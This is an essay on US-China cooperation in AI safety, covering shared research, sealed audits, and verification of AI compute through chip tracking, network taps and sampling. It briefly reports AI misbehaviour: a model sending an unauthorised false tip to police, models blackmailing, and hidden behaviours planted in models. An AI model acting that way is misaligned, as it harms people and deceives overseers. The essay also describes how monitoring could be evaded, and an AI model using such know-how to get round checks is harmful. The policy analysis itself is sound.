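An audit is harder to seal than an evaluation, because the auditor decides what to try next after seeing each result. Human auditors will remember what they saw. If an AI does the audit, one side must supply that AI and the other must trust it. If the audit reported only a one-word accusation, it would settle very little, since the accused state would deny it and the evidence would stay inside the facility. The two sides could agree in advance to let a small joint team examine the evidence there after an accusation. Google piloted confidential testing with outside evaluators in 2026, but no rival states seem to have tried a sealed interpretability audit.

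Auditors from a third country would have less reason to exploit a fault or invent one. In the same pilot, Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's model, which is the nearest thing to a trial, but that was an evaluation rather than an audit, and China was not involved. Britain has the expertise, but its institute studied Kimi K3 jointly with the American one, so Beijing would probably not consider Britain neutral. A smaller state might lack specialists, depend on both powers for chips or trade, and be easier for them to spy on. Washington and Beijing could each pick one auditor from a list acceptable to both, and require the two auditors to publish any disagreement. A neutral auditor would still miss as much as any other auditor using the same tools.

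Developers can also publish their auditing methods while keeping their own models private. Sheshadri and colleagues released their 56 models, training data and investigator, so a Chinese laboratory can practise finding planted faults before auditing its own AI. This helps each state find faults in its own systems without exposing them to the other, although neither learns what the other found. A hostile developer can also learn from the published methods which tools to train its models against. Auditors could keep a few tools secret for this reason, but a rival would then have to accept findings from a method it could not examine.

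## Which safety research rivals can share

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, whose 2025 paper is about which AI safety research rivals could do together, give two reasons why sharing was possible. Both countries gained, because an unauthorised launch by either could have started a war that neither wanted. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

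American policymakers were more reluctant to share the locks with Pakistan. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), they feared that firmer control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them closer to launch, increasing the overall danger. This is an example of risk compensation. RAND warns that sharing the "seatbelts and brakes" of AI could likewise help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously", since people are more likely to use AI for strategically important work if they can control it.

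Another problem is that some safety methods make an AI model more capable, whereas the nuclear locks didn't make bombs more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which means training a model on people's grades.

### Four risks and four kinds of research

Bucknall and colleagues name four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

- The research might advance everyone's AI capabilities, including dangerous ones.
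- It might advance the rival's capabilities in particular.
- It might expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, such as weapons or power grids.
- It might give a hostile partner a way to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software.

They then apply these risks to four areas of research.

| Area | Advances everyone | Advances the rival | Exposes secrets | Opens a route for harm |
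|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely | Mostly avoidable | Possible, especially with hardware | A hidden flaw could let a cheat pass |
| Shared protocols | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless very detailed | Little, but states may bend standards in their own favour |
| Shared infrastructure | Possible | Possible, but hard to hide | Possible, if it builds on national systems | Misuse and tampering |
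| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Yes, if they include ways to draw out more ability | Yes, for weapons and cyberattacks | Depends on access to models and test systems |

They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas, though they don't advise rivals to avoid the other two. Verification is easier because it confirms or refutes a specific claim. Checking whether a model learned from one particular dataset reveals much less than trying to discover what data it learned from. Each side is also more likely to trust a verification method it helped develop. Protocols are easier because they mostly record what all the parties already know.

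Bucknall and colleagues rank the areas by risk and leave the benefits of each to later research. Sharing a protocol that contains nothing new can't reveal much, but its lack of novelty may also mean that it does little to improve safety.

### One example from each area

Researchers are developing ways to prove which data a model was trained on. Such a proof could support a claim like Moonshot's that it removed hacking material before training. American and Chinese researchers could develop the method on small models and public data, so neither side would have to reveal secrets. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find bugs, to guard against hidden flaws. Using the method would be harder than developing it, because somebody would still have to check that the secret dataset contained no hacking material. The favourable conclusion about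 verification therefore applies better to the research than to later inspections.

A common definition of an AI incident is a good test case for sharing protocols. A definition that required actual harm might leave out the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, which the site marked as spam, while one that covered any unauthorised action would probably include it. Two governments could agree on a definition without revealing anything about their models, although the reports they later exchanged might expose weaknesses. They might also fight over the wording. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese organisations pushed favourable telecommunications standards through an international body, then used trade rules as cover for imposing them on foreign companies in China, but they consider such misuse the exception.

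A shared computing cluster for safety experiments is a much riskier project. It could give academics the large amounts of compute some of this work requires, and let both countries try out verification methods. Neither could easily use it to get ahead in secret, because the other would see what it was running. But a partner could tamper with the chips, which could also be used to train more dangerous models. The United States would also be giving Chinese researchers compute that its export controls are meant to deny them. Software is easier to share. In a pilot exercise, an international network of government AI institutes used testing software from Britain and Singapore that reveals little about either country's own systems.

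Evaluations are risky for rivals to share because a technique for measuring a model's full ability can also improve the model. Bucknall and colleagues note that telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and that some developers now include this in a model's standing instructions. A good test of a dangerous skill also shows a developer whether it is getting closer to building that skill. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that if exchanging technical details is too risky, the two countries could discuss broader approaches to testing. Tests for false or biased answers are safer to share. Cooperation would also help with tests in many languages, which need people who know each language and culture.

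### Giving a rival the solution to alignment

None of the four areas covers alignment training, although a good alignment method might be the most valuable thing a leader could share. If the leading developer solved alignment and gave the method to its rivals, several countries could have powerful AI systems that did what their developers intended. The leader would have a selfish reason to share the method, as the United States had with the nuclear locks, because an uncontrolled Chinese AI could harm Americans too.

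The rival would have to be willing to use the method, which depends on the safety tax. Suppose a rival has a 50% chance of winning the race and expects a 20% chance of losing control of its AI if it wins. It values winning safely at 1, losing to the leader at 0.2 and a disaster at 0, and it believes the leader's AI is safe. Without the method, its expected value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the method removed the danger but slowed the rival down, the rival would adopt it only if it still had at least a 37.5% chance of winning, since 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

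The next table shows how this minimum changes with the rival's beliefs and hostility.

| Danger the rival sees in its own AI | Value it places on losing | Lowest chance of winning it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 37.5% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 25% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 47% |

A rival that sees little danger would give up almost none of its chance of winning, so the leader should share its evidence of the danger along with the method. In this example, evidence that raised the rival's estimate of the danger from 5% to 20% would make it willing to accept a considerably higher safety tax.

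*Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* argues that alignment research gives developers a competitive edge instead of slowing them down. If so, rivals would eagerly adopt alignment methods that make AI more useful, but the leader would have a reason to keep them to itself.

The Carnegie Endowment suggests weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, it argues, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. A rival that became 2% faster would shorten the leader's lead about as slowly as a 2% safety tax would. But if the technique made an otherwise equally fast rival 25% faster, the rival could close a three-month gap in a year. The leader may not know which case applies, because the effect on a rival's speed is hard to predict.

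A rival may also suspect sabotage. This fear would be reasonable if the leader offered a ready-made training dataset, since AuditBench planted hidden behaviours in models using only a few thousand conversations. The rival could instead use the leader's method to make its own data. For example, a Chinese company could copy Anthropic's method of training a model on ethical advice, have its own model write the answers, and test whether the trained model behaved better. This would be harder if the rival's researchers could not understand the method, as might well happen if advanced AI systems had invented it.

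Open scrutiny can reduce rivals' suspicion of shared safety methods. Cryptographers from many countries tried to break the candidates for the Advanced Encryption Standard before the United States adopted the winner, which now protects most of the world's financial transactions. But intelligence agencies have also subverted the process for setting encryption standards, so a rival would have good reason to examine any shared method closely.

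Sharing finished models would be even harder to trust. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, notes that a state could share an inferior model and secretly keep a better one. It proposes merging two leading American and Chinese laboratories into one that would stay at the frontier, so that both countries had access to the best AI. But each government would still have to believe that the other had no better project elsewhere.

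### What American and Chinese researchers have shared since 2025

American and Chinese researchers have agreed on what to study. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting in Singapore in April 2025. A second meeting in May 2026 drew more than 100 participants from 13 countries and produced an updated agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Its contributors include employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on the American side, and of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei on the Chinese side.

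Bengio and colleagues compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but cooperate on aviation safety. Their list of areas where rivals share an interest includes certain verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. They cite Bucknall and colleagues for the list, although that paper ranked evaluations among the harder areas for cooperation. A companion report is a good example of a shared protocol. It sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it, and draws on developers' own practices and on rules from the United States, China, Singapore and the EU.

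The agenda shows that many experts agree, but it doesn't bind any government or company. Its contributors include two people from a think tank under China's industry ministry, but nobody with a US government affiliation. None of them are from Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai, which make some of China's strongest open-weight models.

Informal dialogues have helped identify topics for cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues report that Western and Chinese academics at one such meeting picked out verification as a promising area. American and Chinese researchers have also long written papers together. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, though most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. The complete figures stop before 2023, so they don't show whether more recent rivalry has reduced this collaboration.

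Testing practices have become more alike too. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for frontier risks have moved closer to American and British ones and use shared methods. But it notes that Chinese laboratories in general had not yet systematically adopted tests for dangerous capabilities.

Developers probably share more through ordinary publication than through any of these meetings. A Chinese company can read how Anthropic reduced blackmail in its models, and an American one can read how Moonshot filtered its training data, without their governments negotiating first. Filtering may be especially useful to share, because Bengio and colleagues consider it the safeguard currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model.

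They recommend shared filters for weapons-related material, but a detailed filter might reveal which information a government considers most dangerous. Filters for child sexual abuse material are easier to share because the science is comparatively mature, and the main obstacles are agreeing on a standard and getting it adopted.

Sharing more safety research would not by itself make developers use it. Bengio and colleagues say existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them.

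### Publishing nearly all frontier research

The AI 2040 proposal goes much further and would have the United States and China agree to "total research transparency", in which developers publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments immediately. Model weights and some training data would stay secret. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the proposal, compares this with three alternatives and gives very rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

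| Option | Who sees the research | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors from both countries, with edited reports for outsiders | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who stay on a sealed site | About 14% |
| Ban on large-scale AI research | There is no such research to see | Not applicable |

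Under total transparency, the data centres used for research could send out only about one megabyte a second, and everything they sent would go into a public database. Copying a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, at one byte per parameter, would take 32 days at that speed. If a thief could use only 1% of the traffic to hide the weights, copying them would take almost nine years. The public record matters as much as the speed limit because it makes a large transfer harder to hide.

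One argument for publishing so much is that it would change companies' incentives. A company might now develop an AI that reasons in a form people can't read, because this could give it an advantage over competitors. If everyone saw the technique immediately, the company would gain much less from it. Outside researchers could also check the evidence that a model was safe, look for hidden loyalties and help enforce an agreement. More of them could do alignment research using the latest models.

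The main objection is that the leader would give away its lead. This seems decisive for a state acting alone. If American companies published everything and Chinese ones did not, the United States would keep its advantage in compute but lose most of its advantage in methods. Under a verified agreement that limited both countries, the lead would be worth less, because neither could use it to race ahead. But the lead would matter again if the agreement collapsed, so leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose the plan.

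Published algorithms would also help secret projects, which might go undetected under an agreement. The proposal would therefore slow the invention of new algorithms, so that most progress comes from more compute, which inspectors can track more easily than ideas. Some readers of *AI 2040 Plan A*, the forum post that announced the proposal, doubt that this is enough. One warns that new techniques could make existing open-weight models dangerously capable, and that the proposal doesn't account for the advantage of being first. If a rival needed two months to copy an idea, for instance, the inventor would still have a two-month lead and some reason to race.

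Transparency could also discourage some safety research. A company might avoid looking for misbehaviour in its models if it could not keep embarrassing results private. Filtered transparency, in which only auditors and a limited group of other researchers see the results, would reduce this problem. But the public would have to trust those people to notice mistakes.

By these rough guesses, filtered transparency would still leak nearly half of all algorithmic progress, mainly because researchers would go home remembering what they had seen. Its advantage is that governments could start with it and publish more later, but they couldn't take back what they had published.

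## Verifying a rival's AI work through its chips and data centres

Two rivals could share most of their safety research and still not know what the other was running in its data centres. If they agreed to limit training, or to use only models that had passed certain tests, each would need a way to check that the other was complying. Most proposals start with compute, because chips are much harder to hide than algorithms. One person can memorise an algorithm, but a frontier model needs many thousands of specialised chips and the power to run them.

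The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims that states might want to check, including the size of a training run, the results of evaluations and the safety tests a developer applied. Compute is relevant to all of these claims because every training run and test uses chips. The essay *If you can't trust, then verify* compares AI chips to the fissile material that nuclear inspectors track. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a handful of factories, most of them owned by Taiwan's TSMC, make nearly all of those chips.

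Frontier projects have also become harder to hide as they have grown. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. If the trends it describes continue, the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 will contain two million chips and need 9 gigawatts of power, about as much as nine large nuclear reactors produce.

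### Finding the chips

A verifier would probably begin with sales records. Outsiders can estimate who owns the leading AI chips without inspectors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* does so using sales volumes, company accounts, capital spending and studies of large data centres. Under an agreement, auditors could also count chips as they left the factory and match each one to a site.

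Satellite imagery can locate large data centres, but it gives poor estimates of how many chips they hold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using it alongside other methods. Cottier and Bye's satellite estimate for Huawei's Horinger site ranged from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so a large training cluster could go uncounted.

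Power monitoring can also miss a modest site. Each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 30,000 chips need roughly 40 megawatts, which a large factory might use. A whistleblower could still reveal the site, since many people would have to build and run it. Inspectors could then visit if the agreement allowed inspections of undeclared sites.

*Introducing Plan A* describes the AI 2040 proposal, which would combine several of these methods. Both governments would order chip companies to supply only licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check that they complied. Most existing chips are in giant data centres, and the auditors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Each country would then move its chips to licensed sites that the other could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates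 that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips.

The missing 1.5% is near the pessimistic end of the project's own range. The detailed estimate, quoted in a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, is for a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the agreement. The project is 80% confident that such an effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. According to the post itself, members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain.

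The record on smuggling suggests that 98.5% would be an impressive result. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China in violation of US export controls, or about 3% of the world's total. Inspectors under an agreement would have far better access than export officials do, and some smuggled chips may be easy to find once inspectors can search inside China. But the width of the interval shows how hard it is to work out afterwards where chips went.

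### What the hidden chips could train

Suppose the world has 2 million H100-class chips and a state hides 1.5% of them, or 30,000. Each can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a well-run training job. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the hidden chips could perform

30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is more than four times the 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. But if the largest training runs grew 4.1-fold a year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, they reached about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations by March 2026, about fifteen times what the hidden chips could perform.

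But the real stock is much larger than 2 million. If 660,000 chips were 3% of the total, the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The AI 2040 proposal assumes that an agreement comes a few years later, when there will be many more. The comment quotes a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for the chance of detection.

| World stock, in H100-equivalents | Hidden 1.5% | Operations in 90 days | Compared with GPT-4 |
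|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 30,000 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 4 times |
| 22 million | 330,000 | 1 × 10²⁷ | 49 times |
| 100 million | 1.5 million | 4.7 × 10²⁷ | 220 times |

So the same hidden percentage becomes more dangerous as the world builds more chips. A project as large as the one in the last row could train a model larger than any the trend implies for early 2026. It would still have far less compute than the monitored sites, and *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that it would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. That estimate depends on algorithms improving slowly in the meantime. A state that had stolen a declared model's weights could also skip the training and run the model on its hidden chips.

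### Following one request through the MIRI design

Once a state has found most of its rival's chips, it needs to know what they are being used for. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a way to check this without exposing the data centre's secrets. Each country would be the prover at its own sites and the verifier at the other's. At a Chinese data centre, for example, China would be the prover and the United States the verifier. Suppose a customer asks a model there to fix a bug in some code.

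1. The request reaches a group of perhaps a few hundred chips through an optical fibre, their only link with the outside. A splitter copies the light to an American network tap, a device that reads the traffic without interrupting it. The model's answer leaves by the same fibre, and the tap reads that too.
2. The tap makes a hash commitment to each slice of traffic. It has no software to attack, and it can't tell where one request ends and the next begins. Only the hashes leave the building. China recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap is sending nothing else.
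3. China keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, which is a list of claims about what each run of hashes contains.
4. Days or months later, the United States picks hashes at random, including one from this request. It sends its choice over a link that can carry signals in only one direction.
5. China feeds the matching traffic, the model and a record of the settings into a sealed room inside its own data centre. The room holds at least three small computer clusters, of which China, the United States and a third party each trust one. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes and runs the request again. Software then checks whether the model was on an approved list and whether anyone used it for a forbidden purpose.
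6. The clusters compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree. If all is well, the United States may learn only that the hashes it chose passed. If not, it learns which hashes belong to the suspicious traffic.

China fails the challenge outright if it can't produce traffic that matches a hash. The two sides must investigate if the second run gives a different result from the first, because the cause may be a false record, a technical fault or a forbidden workload. They must also investigate if the clusters give different results.

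The second run has to match the first exactly, or a cheat could hide information in the differences. An exact match is hard to get because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. A machine that keeps three digits would add 0.4 to 100 and get 100, then add another 0.4 and get 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round it to 101. Cankaya's related paper *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a checker can reproduce a model's output to the last bit, even on a different kind of chip, without slowing the original run. The prover must record the type of chip, the software and a few other settings, and avoid operations that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

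Arms inspectors have similarly monitored a site's boundary rather than its interior. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

### Why the design avoids a chip that both sides must trust

The confidential test that Google piloted relied on a chip's signature to prove what software was running. Cankaya advises researchers to give much lower priority to building processors that two rival states could both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding circuits, by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, and that this change is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control tried for three decades to build electronics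 that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

In Cankaya's design, each state trusts its own electronics and monitors what the other's equipment sends out. The parts that both must trust are optical or mechanical, such as splitters, one-way links and enclosures. One common kind of splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

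The United States might still hide a message in the timing or colour of the light from its tap. To prevent this, Chinese equipment turns the signal into electricity and back into light, and can send it on at random times. China could alter the hashes during this step, so another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the American device for comparison.

Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips, which are too complex for a state to trust unless it made them. Cankaya proposes that a small, simple computer that the verifier trusts give the inputs to a powerful one that it doesn't, without revealing the answer the prover claimed. A sabotaged chip then can't just repeat that answer, and can match it only by doing the calculation.

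A 2026 conference paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describes a similar gateway in more detail. The paper does not address undeclared chips or which workloads to allow.

### When cheating is not worth the risk

No monitoring system would catch everything, but it may not have to. Cankaya borrows the idea of a covert adversary from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. This is an opponent that will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden, as a state inside an agreement would. If *q* is the probability of detection, *C* the cost of being caught and *G* the gain from cheating, the state has no reason to cheat when

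*qC* > *G*.

Random sampling can make *q* high with little computing. If a fraction *p* of workloads breaks the rules and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 0.1% of workloads break the rules and the verifier checks 3,000, that chance is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The result doesn't depend on the total number of workloads, so a large data centre needs no more checks than a small one. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, running continuously, could do enough checks.

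The drawback is that even a tiny fraction of requests can be a large number. The 200,000-chip fleet in Cankaya's example answers about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% is 17 million. If a state needed only 1,000 forbidden answers a day, checking 3,000 samples would have a 0.02% chance of catching it, rising to about 6% after a year of daily checks. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing a secret commercial service or a large research programme than at exposing a few dangerous questions about weapons.

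Detection also deters less if a state caught cheating can blame a technical fault. Suppose a state would gain 10 from cheating and lose 20 if caught, and the chance of detection, *q*, is 95%. Its expected loss is 19, so it should comply. If its rival would accept a technical excuse 60% of the time, the expected loss falls to 0.95 × 0.4 × 20 = 7.6, and cheating becomes worthwhile. Even perfect detection would raise the expected loss only to 8.

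Checking more samples can help the verifier distinguish cheating from a chance run of honest errors. Suppose honest errors cause a mismatch in 0.1% of checks, and cheating raises the rate to 0.2%. The verifier sets the alarm at a number of mismatches that an honest prover would reach only about 1% of the time.

| Checks | Expected mismatches, honest prover | Expected mismatches, cheat | Alarm level | Chance of catching the cheat |
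|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 26% |
| 30,000 | 30 | 60 | 44 | 99% |

This works only if both sides know how often errors occur when nobody is cheating. One reader commenting on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, the draft's version on LessWrong, warns that a cheat could trigger no more alarms than the usual number of false ones, gradually teaching the verifier to dismiss alarms. Many of the false alarms would probably come from the software that judges whether a request had a forbidden purpose, since purpose is open to interpretation.

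Cankaya accepts that it is a serious problem to determine whether a mismatch comes from error or cheating. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every bug as cheating, but it won't deter cheating if the verifier excuses every mismatch. The draft calls for testing to identify common faults, and for an agreed series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice. It doesn't specify those investigations, so the two governments would still have to negotiate them, even though the system's credibility depends on them.

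### Six layers and three approaches

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification rather than relying on any one device. Each layer could in principle check an agreement by itself.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own activity | States may not trust the suppliers, and might have to replace insecure chips |
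| Network taps | Separate devices read the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power use, for example, to see whether the declared work accounts for it | Nobody has solved some of the technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
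| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications reveal violations | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

If each of the six layers had a 40% chance of exposing a violation, and the layers were independent, together they would have a 95% chance. In practice they are not fully independent. A government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. But it would have trouble defeating both the human and technical layers with the same method. The human layers also need little preparation, whereas Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

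Cankaya's design is a detailed version of the second layer. It avoids the need for redesigned hardware by mainly reading the traffic that enters and leaves a group of chips, and less of the traffic between them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, considers a scheme with a similar division of labour. Narrow-purpose verification hardware in each data centre would collect evidence, which would then be analysed in a separate data centre that both sides had verified. This shared centre would serve the same purpose as Cankaya's sealed rooms. A single site would be easier to guard than a room in every data centre, but provers would have to send their confidential data to it.

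American and Chinese researchers have begun to discuss these options together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) examines how to turn goals for AI governance into specific claims that a state could check. It discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Baker and colleagues' interviews and whistleblower programmes seem to fit best under oversight, and their taps and sensors under infrastructure. Shih and colleagues say some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and contact with governments and industry.

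The best-known tool for a proof-based approach is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. China could use one to prove that an approved model had produced a certain answer, without letting any American device near the model. Cankaya treats this as a possible replacement for the sealed room, but the proofs take a lot of computing. One system needed 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a fairly small model with 13 billion parameters.

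With sampling, even this slow method looks almost practical. A hundred such chips could complete about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to rule out a breach rate above 0.028% in the 200,000-chip fleet. Cankaya extrapolates that a model 100 times as large would need 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of the fleet. But standard systems of this kind reveal the model's architecture, and reproducing the exact rounding inside a proof is still an open problem.

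### Prototypes, costs and readiness

Verification hardware exists mostly as components and small trials. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two trials. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is the right kind of test, but a state's intelligence agencies would attempt something much larger than defeating the monitoring on a rack in a friendly laboratory.

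The taps themselves should be cheap. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps at a data centre's outer boundary would cost less than 0.01% of the site's cost, and taps on the much heavier traffic between the machines inside about 0.2% to 1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, the boundary taps would cost less than $1 million and the internal ones $20 million to $150 million. Guards, enclosures and sealed rooms would cost extra. Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept a total below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

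Estimates of when these verification methods could be ready range from one year to several. *Introducing Plan A* reports that the monitoring technology would take one to two years. The Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), suggests that states could verify large data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended that the US government coordinate efforts to build a fully verifiable data centre and fund verification research. These were still recommendations in 2026, which suggests that a serious effort had barely begun.

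One reader of Cankaya's draft argues for starting with data that cloud companies already collect, such as how busy their chips are, to flag sites that might be training a model. A flag would trigger an inspection even if it proved nothing. Cankaya doubts that such coarse measurements would be enough against a state determined to cheat, because they reveal too little about which model is running and why. The two positions are compatible if states begin with rough warnings and add finer checks as the technology matures.

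### Hidden sites and better algorithms

Taps can't monitor a data centre that inspectors haven't found. When a LessWrong reader raised this, Cankaya agreed that hidden sites are a very important problem but treated them as outside the scope of the design. The other layers, mainly chip tracking, whistleblowers and intelligence, have to deal with them.

A cheating state might also spread its chips across many small buildings, or use consumer devices. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that delays and memory limits make many small chips far less useful than their combined speed suggests. The largest decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale. This is reassuring for 2026, but researchers are working hard on training methods that need less communication, partly for commercial reasons.

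Better algorithms would let a state do more with the same hidden chips. Suppose the amount that can be done with a given amount of compute doubles each year. After five years, the 30,000 hidden chips in the earlier example could do in 90 days what would now take 3 × 10²⁷ operations. That is about twice the trend estimate for the largest training runs of early 2026. If algorithms improved by only 20% a year, the chips could do what would now take 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations.

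In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic says that researchers will probably find and publish a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that controls on giant data centres do nothing to stop them. *AI 2040* proposes limits on new algorithms partly to prevent this. Another commenter argues that about 90% of algorithmic progress helps only at large scale. If that is right, a hidden project would benefit much less than I calculated, but a single advance that works at small scale could be enough to overturn an agreement. Some participants would prefer to restrict the supply of chips, so that any hidden share stays small in absolute terms.

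### Secret work and leaks at monitored sites

A state could also try to run forbidden work on declared chips and send out the results by routes that bypass the tap, such as radio or power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* surveys these routes and ways to block them, such as filters, enclosures and jamming. Cankaya concludes from this survey that keeping secret communication below kilobits per second is a much more realistic goal than eliminating it.

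Copying a model with 2.8 trillion parameters out of a data centre at one kilobit a second would take about 700 years, at one byte per parameter. But the same channel could carry around 20 words of text a second, so a state could still use it to secretly ask a forbidden question and read the answer. Inspectors could make secret work harder by periodically filling a machine's memory with random data and asking for pieces of it back. A machine that had kept something else in its memory would have to fetch the missing data from elsewhere, and inspectors might notice the delay. Nobody seems to have shown yet that a probe on the network can reliably distinguish one server's memory from another's.

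Monitoring equipment might create a security risk, since it puts a rival's devices next to a country's most valuable models. The splitters and recomputed hashes remove much of this risk for the taps. The sealed room is more worrying, because American computers inside it would handle Chinese weights and customers' data. Cankaya warns that even a leak of a few bits from the room could matter. A device could leak one bit just by failing on purpose, so the two sides would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate. Each room might need only three racks of equipment, which makes very strict guarding practical, but a large country would have many such rooms.

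Checking training is harder than checking answers. A request to a finished model is short and self-contained, so a small cluster can repeat it. In training, thousands of chips continually exchange results, and each step depends on the one before. *If you can't trust, then verify* explains that a check might require taking over the whole data centre and rerunning the work from the last saved copy of the model. With newer methods, groups of chips can train separately and exchange results only occasionally, so an inspector might be able to repeat just one group's share. Cankaya suggests verifying the use of models first, and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready. This leaves a gap, because many proposed agreements are mainly about training.

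### Which safety rules this evidence can check

Evidence from chips is most useful for checking compliance with rules about what a computer did. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), limits the number of operations in a training run partly because inspectors could check that limit by tracking chips and their use.

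| Rule | What the evidence could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a certain size | How much work the declared chips did, once methods for checking training are ready | Training on hidden chips |
| Only approved models in use | Which model produced the sampled answers | Rare exceptions and undeclared sites |
| Every model must pass a test before use | That the model in use is the one that passed | Whether the test measures the danger |
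| No use for fraud or cyberattacks | What the sampled requests asked for | Disguised requests and disputed judgements |
| The model must reason in readable text | Whether its design makes it write out its reasoning | Whether the text reflects how it reached its answer |
| The model must be aligned | Which model it is and what it did in the sampled cases | Whether it would behave well in other situations |

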